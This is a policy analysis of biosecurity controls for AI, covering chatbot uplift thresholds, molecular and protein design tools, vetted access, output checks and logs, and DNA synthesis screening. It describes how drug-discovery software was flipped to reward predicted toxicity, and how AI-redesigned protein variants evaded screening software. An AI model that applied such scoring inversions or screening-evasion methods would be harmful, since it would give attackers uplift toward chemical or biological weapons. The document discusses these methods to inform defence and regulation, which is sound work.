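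Laboratory trials can also be too slow to inform release decisions. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Filters that block dangerous biological questions also take months to build, so a company that waits for a worrying trial result before starting will be late. If it deploys them early, it can learn how often they refuse legitimate scientists and reduce those mistakes.

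Precaution extends beyond the United States. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models from several countries, 13 of them with downloadable weights, against two limits. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If it crosses the "red line", developers should suspend work on it or withdraw it. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risk.

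Outsiders learn little about a model from a precautionary classification. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic admitted in its April 2026 report on Opus 4.7 that for CB-1, "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards to that model anyway, which is probably the right decision. But if the company can't say what evidence would put a model below the threshold, neither an auditor nor a rival can check the classification, and the company has no clear way to remove it from a model that turns out to be harmless.

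### Why there is no numerical floor yet

Anterola and colleagues could base a common floor for cyberattacks on a test that covered a whole attack, was accepted by several groups, and was still hard enough to distinguish between models. They looked for a biological test with the same three properties and found none. Their best candidate, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers one part of a biological attack. Anthropic's expert trials cover most of the attack, but other companies don't run them and outsiders can't repeat them. Anterola and colleagues list no test that specifically measures delivery. They conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical floor for biology.

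They do describe how a future floor would work. Panels of experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, with a range of uncertainty. A computer would then run many simulations, each drawing one value per stage from those ranges and multiplying the values together. The floor would apply if the model at least doubled the overall chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations.

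This rule would be fairly cautious. If experts were very unsure, their ranges would be wide and more simulations would show a doubling, so the floor would be more likely to apply. The rule would also give a company a reason to prefer experts who are confident that its model is harmless, so someone other than the company should choose the panel.

Anterola and colleagues add that the improvement must come mainly from obtaining materials, preparing the organism or delivering it. They argue that models already help with planning about as much as they can, and that further gains there would change little. That may be true when new models are compared with current ones, but it is harder to defend when they are compared with having no AI. In their own formula, doubling the chance of success at planning doubles the overall chance, just as doubling it at delivery does.

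The floor was also designed for attacks that could kill on the scale of a pandemic, far above the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. A model could therefore make a smaller but still catastrophic attack much easier without reaching the floor.

### Waiting for data or setting a trigger

One response is to wait for better evidence before setting any legal threshold. A threshold based on guesses could block useful research on vaccines and drugs, and an agency might find a bad test hard to abandon once companies had built their procedures around it. The laboratory trial partly supports this view, because experts relying on their own judgement greatly overestimated what novices could do. METR's author wants such trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still informative. The first trial cost $1.9 million, no more than some knowledge tests.

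But trials will never be able to show how often a complete biological attack would succeed. They can only measure how well people do laboratory work with harmless organisms, so experts will always have to estimate the rest. A legislature that waited for a biological equivalent of the cyber range would probably not act until after an attack.

The other response is to set a precautionary trigger. For example, a law could require basic biological safeguards for any model that outperforms specialists on an agreed virology test. An outsider could check that fairly easily. Anterola and colleagues reject this trigger for their own floor because frontier models already meet it, so it wouldn't distinguish between them. That lack of distinction seems acceptable for basic safeguards, because the law would still bind companies that don't already apply them and would change little for the rest.

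Such a trigger needs an exemption process, or it would burden harmless models permanently. A developer could earn an exemption through a supervised trial whose confidence interval excluded a doubling of success. The 2025 trial would not have qualified, because its interval reached 2.62. A larger trial might qualify, and researchers could get more information from each participant by measuring how far people progress instead of only whether they finish.

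On balance, the precautionary trigger is better for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can adjust the safeguards within weeks if a later trial shows that they are too strict or too weak. METR's author also makes this ability to adjust a condition for relying on periodic trials. A developer that publishes weights can't adjust the safeguards afterward, so it would need the evidence before release. With completion rates as low as those of 2025, getting that evidence would take a trial several times larger than any so far.

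## Monitoring AI systems that design molecules

The trials in the previous section mostly tested chatbots, which help people by explaining things. A molecular design tool proposes molecules, and a scientist decides which to make. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls such tools "a different threat surface" from language models.

Most biological AI models pose no substantial risk, according to Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*. Academic researchers build most of them and often publish the weights. No binding rules exist to prevent misuse of these models.

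### How a design tool finds a molecule

Lawfare quotes an estimate of more than 10⁶⁰ possible molecules that drug developers could search, far too many to make or even list. A design tool narrows the search with two kinds of model. A generator, trained on known molecules, produces plausible candidates. Predictors then score each candidate on properties such as toxicity and how strongly it would bind to a protein involved in a disease. The program uses the best candidates to guide the next round. After many rounds, chemists make and test a few of the highest scorers.

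Drug-design programs can use a toxicity predictor to avoid poisonous molecules, but a user can change the scoring so that the program searches for them instead. In a hypothetical example, candidate A scores 8 for effectiveness and 6 for toxicity, while candidate B scores 7 and 1. A program that subtracts toxicity from effectiveness ranks B higher, by 6 to 2. If a user changes the program to add toxicity, it ranks A higher, by 14 to 8. Removing the predictor would prevent this misuse but would also let more harmful drug candidates through to testing.

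Tools for proteins and genomes learn from biological sequences. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evo models wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked. Some virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* doubted that AI would make pathogens worse than nature already does.

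### The 2022 demonstration

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, was invited to speak about misuse at a Swiss arms-control conference in 2021. Its researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never considered the subject. To prepare, Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues modified their drug-discovery software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 molecules within hours. They included a known nerve agent and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The team published the result as a warning and briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

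The 40,000 structures were those whose predicted scores passed a cut-off the researchers chose, so a stricter cut-off would have produced fewer. King's College London calls the molecules "highly toxic", but nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* rightly notes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a search, but not whether the new structures were as toxic as predicted. Predictions can be poor for unfamiliar molecules. *In silico drug discovery pipelines targeting antibiotic resistance* warns that, in antibiotic discovery, flawed data can make a model look more accurate than it proves to be in other laboratories.

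Even after a correct prediction, someone would still have to make the weapon and deliver it, as in a biological attack. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, add that known chemical weapons would be easier to produce than new ones, so a list of new candidates is of little help to an attacker. They also point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, covers new chemicals used as weapons as well as the ones it lists.

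The researchers recommended that developers offer models through hosted services, which keep the weights on the developer's servers, and that scientists have a hotline for reporting misuse. According to Hendrix's *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, they also wanted an industry code of conduct. These measures were all voluntary, and few developers of biological tools seem to have adopted anything similar. One survey cited by Hanke and colleagues found that fewer than 1.5 per cent of more than 1,100 biological models had any safeguards against misuse. Another, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the share at 3 per cent of 375 tools.

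### What a threshold could measure

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says 61.5 per cent of the most worrying tools are fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. Chan and colleagues report that the index also showed no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easily people could get it. If developers had been holding back their riskiest tools, the more dangerous ones should have been harder to get.

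The index relies on expert ratings, but a legal threshold would need something that outsiders can measure. An agency could measure a tool's accuracy on hazardous classes of molecule by testing how well it ranks a confidential set of molecules with known properties. This addresses the danger fairly directly, and a second team could repeat the test. But Chan and colleagues warn that models can pass some sequence-based tests by using simple statistical features, such as sequence length, without recognizing what the sequence does. The agency would have to design its test set to exclude such shortcuts and keep it under strong security, since the answers would themselves be hazardous information.

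Novelty is easier to measure, because a computer can compare a design with every known sequence, but novelty alone is a poor measure of danger. ESM3, a protein model, designed a working fluorescent protein that matched its closest known relative at only 58 per cent of positions. A random string of amino acids would be even more novel but would almost certainly do nothing. A design that closely resembles a known pathogen is not very novel but may be dangerous. Novelty is therefore more useful for predicting which designs a safety check will miss than for deciding which tools need checking.

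The most convincing measure of a design tool's ability is how often its designs work in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues cite one family of models whose antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that kill microbes, showed activity in 97 per cent of cases. Computer predictions can't replace such tests. Hanke and colleagues describe redesigned versions of hazardous proteins that were not active enough when researchers tested them. But regulators can't ask a developer to make dangerous molecules and count how many work, so the tests would have to use harmless stand-ins, and a tool that does well on a stand-in may do badly on the hazard it represents. The tests are also slow and expensive for a university group.

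Ease of use matters because a tool that only specialists can operate gives novices less help. An agency could give non-experts a harmless design task and see how many complete it, but the result would depend on how they access the tool. Someone who downloads the weights needs the skill to install them and enough computing power to run them, while a hosted version may need only a web browser. Hosting also makes the tool easier to supervise. A chatbot that runs the tool for its user makes it even easier to use, so an unchanged tool could pass this test one year and fail it the next.

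All four measures require a trained model. Hanke and colleagues propose starting a review earlier, if the developer could reasonably expect the model to have an ability of concern or plans to train it on sensitive pathogen data. This is more practical for design tools than for chatbots because many design tools have a stated purpose from the outset. For example, a team that sets out to predict which viral mutations escape immunity can reasonably expect its model to do so. Funders could require the review before paying for the work.

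The data condition is the better basis for a verifiable threshold because an auditor can check a list of training data, whereas experts may disagree about what a developer should have expected. Its main weakness is that the head of a research project would normally have to report that the project needs review, and might stay silent to avoid delay or protect future funding. RAND is developing a calculator for developers to assess their own tools, but it won't serve as a safety certificate. A sensible approach would be to select tools for review based on their data and stated purpose, then use laboratory tests on harmless stand-ins to decide how strict the controls should be.

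### Why thresholds for chatbots and compute miss small models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps a person make or use a weapon. The usual tests consist of written questions, so a protein model would score zero however good its designs were. It also can't refuse a request, because it works on sequences and has no representation of its user's intent. Chatbots that write protein sequences can refuse, but Chan and colleagues cite a test in which a model's refusals poorly predicted how dangerous its sequences were.

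Compute thresholds have a different problem. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the European Union presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that a 2023 US order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion DNA letters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each letter:

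6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

Evo 2's training compute was about a fifth of the European threshold and 2 per cent of the American one. A specialized tool also probably wouldn't count as general-purpose under the European rule. The US order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded that about twentyfold, but the order would not have covered a model trained on small molecules with less than 10²⁶ operations.

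Lowering the compute threshold further wouldn't solve the problem. *Sequence-Based Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction and Its Applications in Drug Discovery* notes that some predictors need very little computing power and argues that skilled people could in theory misuse them to design toxins. A threshold low enough to include these predictors would also include thousands of harmless research models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) made the same general point, that rules written for large language models don't work well for tools that need less computation and are often open source. Toh and Jain propose stricter access rules for models specialized in areas such as biological design than for general models of equal ability.

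### Withholding hazardous training data

The earliest control is to leave dangerous data out of training. The developer carries this out, though a funder can make it a condition of a grant. Researchers have proposed a scale called Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, to decide which data are dangerous. Datasets that could teach a model more dangerous abilities get stricter access rules.

Withholding training data has better evidence behind it than the other controls. The developers of ESM3's open version and of two Evo models left out some viral sequences. Hanke and colleagues report that the models did worse on tasks relevant to misuse while keeping their general abilities. Withholding data is also the only control that still applies after someone downloads a model, although researchers have partly restored missing abilities by training downloaded models further. It therefore delays misuse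 somewhat and excludes less skilled users, and it works best if the data are also hard to obtain elsewhere.

Withholding data from a model hinders legitimate research, since a vaccine developer may need exactly the viral data that was left out. This control is even weaker for chemical tools, because drug companies need toxicity data to avoid harming patients. The 2022 demonstration used publicly available data, so withholding such data from one model would not have prevented anyone from building another.

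### Vetted access

A developer can instead keep the ability and restrict who uses it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels, with looser rules for a hosted version than for a full copy of the model. A tool's level rises if its developers trained it on new laboratory data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms.

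| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
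| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The example at level 1 is the kind of predictor that skilled people might use to design toxins, according to the review of protein interactions. Carter and Butchello may well be right that such tools add little, but the disagreement shows that outsiders couldn't verify a level from these descriptions alone.

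At level 2, the host would check an email address and an affiliation. At level 3, it would also confirm the user's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for publications or other links to science. At level 4, it would check the project's funding or ask a colleague about it. These checks are a lot of work for a small university group whose staff change every few years, so Carter and Butchello want shared platforms to do them.

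Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would have research institutions do most of the vetting, since they already know their staff. The proposal is modeled on the requirement that banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. A scientist would apply for access through a university or company, which would lose its own access if it repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tool. Services that host these tools would share lists of excluded users so that someone expelled from one couldn't join another. Feldman and colleagues think the services could start immediately, without a new law.

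A shared blacklist run by private companies would need an appeals process, or one mistaken report could end a career. Vetting can also exclude honest people who lack a well-known employer. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for unaffiliated people to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic agents, though institutions could sponsor outsiders. Carter and Butchello worry more that legitimacy checks favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

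Neither proposal includes data on how often vetting fails. A host could measure this by hiring testers to apply under false identities and counting how many are approved. This test would not measure the danger from insiders, who have real identities and a real laboratory. Vetting can reduce the number of possible attackers and make misuse traceable, but the host still has to monitor what approved users do.

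Governments could make vetting compulsory for the few riskiest tools. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) lists this as one option for the United Kingdom. The government would identify these tools, require an assessment of their risks and give unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise.

Vetting is much less effective once approved users can download a model's weights. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, and lets academic users download the weights. A licence can forbid those users to share their copies, but nobody can retrieve a leaked copy. For the most dangerous tools, Hanke and colleagues suggest trusted research environments, which are closed systems where approved scientists can run a model but not copy it. Custodians check the results before they leave the system.

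### Checks on outputs

A host can also examine each design before the user receives it. The simplest method is to check for similarity to known pathogens and toxins, and a more ambitious one is to predict what the design would do. Feldman and colleagues consider both inadequate on their own, since a similarity search misses truly new designs and nobody can yet predict reliably whether a sequence would cause disease. For small molecules, the host could run the same toxicity predictor that drug developers use, but it would flag much legitimate work because many cancer drugs are intentionally toxic.

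Feldman and colleagues want flagged designs to go to a human reviewer instead of being refused automatically. For example, a scientist working on an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble influenza proteins. The system would hold the design, and a reviewer would see that it fits the declared project and release it. If the same sequences came from someone registered to study mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, the reviewer would investigate further.

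There is little evidence that output checks work. The developers of the hosted AlphaFold service explored such checks and blocked a small number of viral proteins. But Hanke and colleagues say that developers usually add safeguards to biological models case by case, without outside tests of whether they work. A user who has downloaded the weights can also run the model without the check.

### A million jobs, ten of them harmful

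Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harmful use is rare. In a hypothetical example, a hosted tool runs one million jobs, ten of which are harmful. A check that detects 95 per cent of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones would flag 9.5 harmful jobs on average and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.005 × 999,990).

The host then runs a second check on the flagged jobs. This check still flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and clears 99 per cent of the false alarms.

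| | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9.5 | 5,000 | 1 in 527 |
| After both checks | 8.6 | 50 | 1 in 7 |

The second check misses about one harmful job in ten, but it makes the remaining list short enough for experts to read properly. Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching slightly more harmful jobs. Raising the first check's detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent would find only 0.4 more harmful jobs, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent would leave reviewers with 4,500 fewer designs to examine.

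The result depends on the two checks using different evidence. If both measured similarity to known hazards, the second would flag most of the same harmless vaccine designs. Even if it cleared 80 per cent of them, 1,000 false alarms would remain instead of 50. A better second check would compare the design with the user's declared project.

The assumed 95 per cent detection rate may also be too high. If eight of the ten harmful designs are new and the check catches only a quarter of new ones, it would flag 3.9 of the ten on average (two new and 1.9 familiar) and still produce 5,000 false alarms. Nobody knows the true share of harmful jobs either. If it were one in a million, the final list would contain about 58 harmless designs for each harmful one.

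### What monitoring costs drug research

Suppose a person spends 15 minutes on each of the 5,010 jobs that the first check flags, and an expert then spends four hours on each of the 59 that remain. The work would take about 1,490 hours a year, slightly less than the 1,600 hours that one full-time reviewer works. Without the second check, experts would spend four hours on every flagged job, which would take about 20,000 hours and require more than 12 people. At $150,000 a year per reviewer, the two-stage system costs about 14 cents per job.

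A large company could easily afford to have experts review flagged designs, but an academic group that offers its tool for free probably couldn't hire even one reviewer. People who understand both pathogens and AI are scarce at any salary. Most flagged designs would come from scientists who study infectious diseases, and a vaccine team could wait days for each one to be reviewed. The organization hosting the tool could approve such a team's whole project in advance, though this would also help a dishonest member of the team.

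The loss of confidentiality may be a harder problem than the cost. Carter and Butchello note that many drug companies closely guard their data and tools as proprietary. A molecule that a company has not yet patented may be among its most valuable secrets, and a reviewer needs to see the design and learn its purpose. In the example, reviewers would look briefly at about 5,000 innocent designs and closely at 50. If the host also sells drugs, its customers would have good reason to object.

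To limit the exposure, the first check could run inside the customer's own systems, with only flagged designs sent to an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality. Large drug companies that build their own tools could keep all the data in-house and let an auditor confirm that the checks are running. They would then be checking themselves, which creates the same conflict of interest that frontier AI companies have, although a drug company gains far less from overlooking a dangerous design than an AI company does from releasing a profitable model.

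### Logs open to inspection

Checks on single outputs can miss a pattern that becomes obvious over weeks. In the example above, someone who ran one harmful job would have about a 14 per cent chance of escaping both checks, but someone who ran ten would almost certainly be caught at least once if the checks erred independently each time. The errors wouldn't be independent if the designs were similar, but a record of each user's jobs would still give the host more evidence than any one design.

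The host would keep the log, which could record who ran each job, the declared purpose, the tool version, the design, any flags and the reviewer's decision. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even the number and pattern of a user's requests could reveal unusual activity. Under Feldman and colleagues' proposal, warning signs would accumulate until they triggered a review, and a person would always decide whether to suspend access. Chan and colleagues sensibly caution that a log's usefulness depends on the process for examining it.

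An outside inspector could not reliably find harmful jobs by reading entries at random. If ten jobs in a million were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Sampling works much better for checking whether the host reviews its flags properly. If the host had failed to do so for 5 per cent of them, a random sample of 59 flags would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. A duty to review flags is therefore verifiable, even though nobody can count the harmful designs that the checks missed. The inspector would need to open only those 59 records, so drug companies would reveal relatively little.

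*Artificial Intelligence as a Multifaceted Toolkit for Antibacterial Drug Discovery against Resistance* calls for audits, in proportion to the risk, of models that combine pathogen genetics with molecular design. No published study appears to show that logs have stopped misuse of a design tool. Banks, the usual precedent, monitor transactions, yet criminals still launder large sums through them. A log also holds every customer's secrets in one place, so hosts should encrypt the logged designs and delete them after a fixed period.

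Developers have no log of how people use a downloaded tool, but part of that record could be attached to the design itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, has developed a metadata standard for informing DNA suppliers of the intended function of a sequence designed by AI. Someone with bad intentions could enter a false function, so suppliers would have to check it.

### Chatbots that operate design tools

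Until recently, using these tools required some expertise. AI agents can now do part of that work. An agent is a chatbot that breaks a goal into steps, runs other programs and acts on their results. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests, and that another agent helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

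A threshold applied to a single model can miss risks that arise when AI systems are combined. A chatbot that is too weak at protein design to reach a biological threshold might still help a novice use a design tool that would otherwise be too difficult. Together they could give the novice an ability that neither provides alone. Testers therefore need to examine the combination, including any laboratory equipment the combined system can control. The company that connects the parts is best placed to pay for this testing, because the developer of an open tool may not know that anyone has connected it to a chatbot.

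The same company can give the agent access only to the tools a task requires, make it ask a person before any step that could be dangerous, and log every tool the agent runs. The chatbot receives the user's request in ordinary language, which the design tool doesn't, so it can refuse an openly harmful request before the design tool starts. The host of a design tool can also require basic identity checks that keep out automated users.

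The evidence for these limits comes mostly from other software. *Risks of AI scientists* recommends combining human regulation, alignment of agents with safe goals, and feedback from the agents' environment, but it does not develop or test attacks on existing systems. Chan and colleagues also caution that researchers have inferred many of these agents' possible failures from AI safety in general and have not yet seen them in laboratory incidents. A fair test would give agents with and without the limits the same harmless tasks, including some that resemble dangerous ones, and compare how many tasks each group completed.

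Unlike most other controls, those on a hosted chatbot can still work after the design tool's weights become public. The chatbot company sees the request and the steps that follow, even if the tool runs on the user's own computer. That could matter a great deal for the eight worrying tools that are already fully open. But these controls protect only against people who need the hosted chatbot. An expert can run the tool directly, and a novice could eventually use a downloadable chatbot instead. Nobody else would then see the design until the user tried to order the DNA or chemicals to make it.

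## Screening orders for DNA and chemicals

A toxin or virus designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. Most laboratories that need a long piece of DNA order it from a specialist company, which can check the order and the customer before delivery. This check, called synthesis screening, still works when the designer used a downloaded tool that keeps no log. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* therefore describes DNA synthesis as a "key choke point" at which digital designs become physical.

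Suppliers are also easier to supervise than software users, because there are far fewer of them and they have premises, staff and sales records. An inspector can place a test order for a hazardous sequence and see whether the supplier refuses it. No similar test exists for people who run open models on their own computers.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for compulsory screening. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter. Most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes, so the AI companies risk little by signing. The manufacturers' support means more, although those that already screen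 would gain from a law that makes their rivals pay for screening too.

### How a supplier checks an order

Screening software compares the ordered sequence, and any protein it encodes, with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Vaccine developers often order pieces of dangerous organisms for legitimate work, so when the software finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to deliver, delay or refuse the order.

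A DNA supplier can reasonably fill a university group's order for part of an anthrax toxin gene if it can confirm that the group works on anthrax vaccines and has the university's approval. If the same order comes from a month-old company with a residential address and no explanation, the supplier should refuse and report the order.

Customers may worry about showing their unpublished designs to a supplier's software. Chan and colleagues describe a system called SecureDNA that compares an order with a hazard database without revealing either one, though staff would presumably still have to ask the customer about a match. They also warn that as researchers add more relatives of pathogens to the reference databases, a match becomes weaker evidence that a sequence is dangerous.

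### Machines, split orders and suppliers that do not screen

Benchtop synthesizers weaken the case for screening orders because they make DNA inside the laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. A manufacturer can build the check into the machine so that it runs only jobs that approved software has cleared. The check has to resist tampering and receive updates as the list of hazards changes. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. All three authors work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that runs a programme on DNA security.

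Each supplier also sees only what a customer buys from it. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment showing that someone could obtain a controlled agent's sequence in parts from several suppliers, because no law restricted any single part. Suppliers could catch this by pooling their records, but because they compete, they would probably need a trusted intermediary. Monrad and colleagues add that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, since laboratories have become better at building genomes from short pieces.

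The most serious gap is that some suppliers don't screen. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. Jason Gammack, whose own company makes DNA, calls this arrangement "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the order. Supporters of legal thresholds see the same competitive pressure among AI companies, although in DNA synthesis the companies under pressure are themselves asking for a legal requirement.

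Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to be screening by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognize hazardous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened, and nine in ten of those recognized a hazardous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never fail. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to keep such buyers uncertain about which suppliers screen. This is hard to combine with public certification, because anyone could look up the certified suppliers and more easily find the rest. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove most of this conflict.

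A country can require only the companies within its reach to screen orders. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI.

### The 2025 test of AI-redesigned proteins

Software that looks for similarity to known hazards may miss a protein that an AI tool has redesigned. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues examined how often this happens and whether better software could prevent it. heise online's *Study* reports that they used an open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems. The test took place entirely on computers.

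Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that thousands of variants got through. This doesn't give a detection rate, because "thousands" out of 75,000 could mean 3 per cent or more than half. The researchers then worked with the companies to update the software. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The improvement was evidently large, but calculating its size would require a starting rate for the same group of sequences.

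The researchers did not make the proteins, so they don't know whether any of the variants would have been toxic. Some of the 3 per cent may well have been harmless. Researchers who tested other redesigned hazardous proteins, described in the previous section, found them insufficiently active. But the 97 per cent figure also depends on predictions about which variants were most dangerous. If those predictions were wrong, the software may have missed working toxins that the figure doesn't count.

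The remaining misses matter less if suppliers report the orders they catch. If errors were independent, the chance that two such variants would both get through would be less than one in 1,000, so a buyer who tried several would almost certainly trigger an alarm. But similar variants would probably produce similar errors, and other suppliers aren't warned if the company that catches an order doesn't share the alarm.

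All these variants started from proteins that were already on a list. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British service that collects scientists' comments for journalists, considers predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous a significant future challenge. US officials tried to address this by changing the legal standard so that, from 13 October 2026, suppliers were to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, the government still had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this (Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). A standard based on function is the right aim, but without a test for function, suppliers can't follow it and inspectors can't enforce it.

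### Ordinary chemicals

Screening is harder for chemicals than for DNA. A DNA sequence shows a supplier fairly precisely what the customer will have, whereas a common industrial chemical could become part of a medicine, a pesticide or a weapon. Phosgene, used as a poison gas in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. The seller has to judge the intended use from the buyer, the quantity and the destination, and almost every buyer of such a chemical is honest.

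Governments have imposed such checks where the list of chemicals is short. European Union law requires sellers of certain ingredients for explosives to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Extending this requirement to every chemical that could be used to make a toxic molecule would cover much of the chemical industry and produce mostly useless reports.

A company that makes molecules to order is a better place to check because, like a DNA supplier, it sees the structure of the finished product. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on the biological equivalents, which are contract research companies and automated laboratories. But a group with its own chemists can buy ordinary materials and do the synthesis itself, so checks on orders are probably a weaker barrier for chemical weapons than for viruses.

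### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them, whether or not they are on its lists. It prohibits them unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is not listed, but a government that uses it as a weapon breaks the convention.

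The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts selected chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their peaceful uses. Governments must declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit those plants. Governments must also declare plants that make large amounts of many unlisted organic chemicals. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

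Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, before the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules included any of these agents. The convention's general ban already made the attack illegal, but governments did not have to declare Novichok agents as scheduled chemicals until June 2020. Some entries cover whole families of related molecules, including ones nobody has made yet, but an AI tool can still propose a molecule outside every family. Even a very long list could include only a tiny fraction of the molecules such a tool can search.

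The general ban covers all of those molecules, but inspectors can't tell from a chemical formula what a compound is meant for. A small laboratory that made a few grams of a new toxic compound would probably not appear in any declaration. The inspection system works best for known chemicals in industrial quantities.

According to Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, a March 2026 OPCW report describes AI tools as already transforming chemical research. Researchers now need less time and expertise to find ways to make a chemical, and the OPCW thinks the same tools could make it easier to design harmful ones. The OPCW wants AI companies to cooperate with it but can't compel them to submit test results or consult it before releasing a model.

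Sofi proposes requiring companies to disclose such tests to an outside body with expertise in these weapons. The convention's 193 members could do much of this through national law without amending the treaty, since they already have to make its prohibitions binding on people and companies in their territory.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar general ban on biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whether they come from nature or from a design tool. An AI-designed protein toxin would also fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers toxic chemicals of any origin.

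The biological convention has no inspectorate and no verification protocol. Negotiators worked on a protocol for years, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on relevant laboratories and outbreaks, but many don't. Verification would be difficult even with a protocol, since vaccine plants use much of the same equipment as weapons programmes, and a small culture can quickly grow into a large stock. Neither convention requires DNA suppliers to screen orders, so any such requirement has to come from national or European law.

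### Screening duties in December 2026

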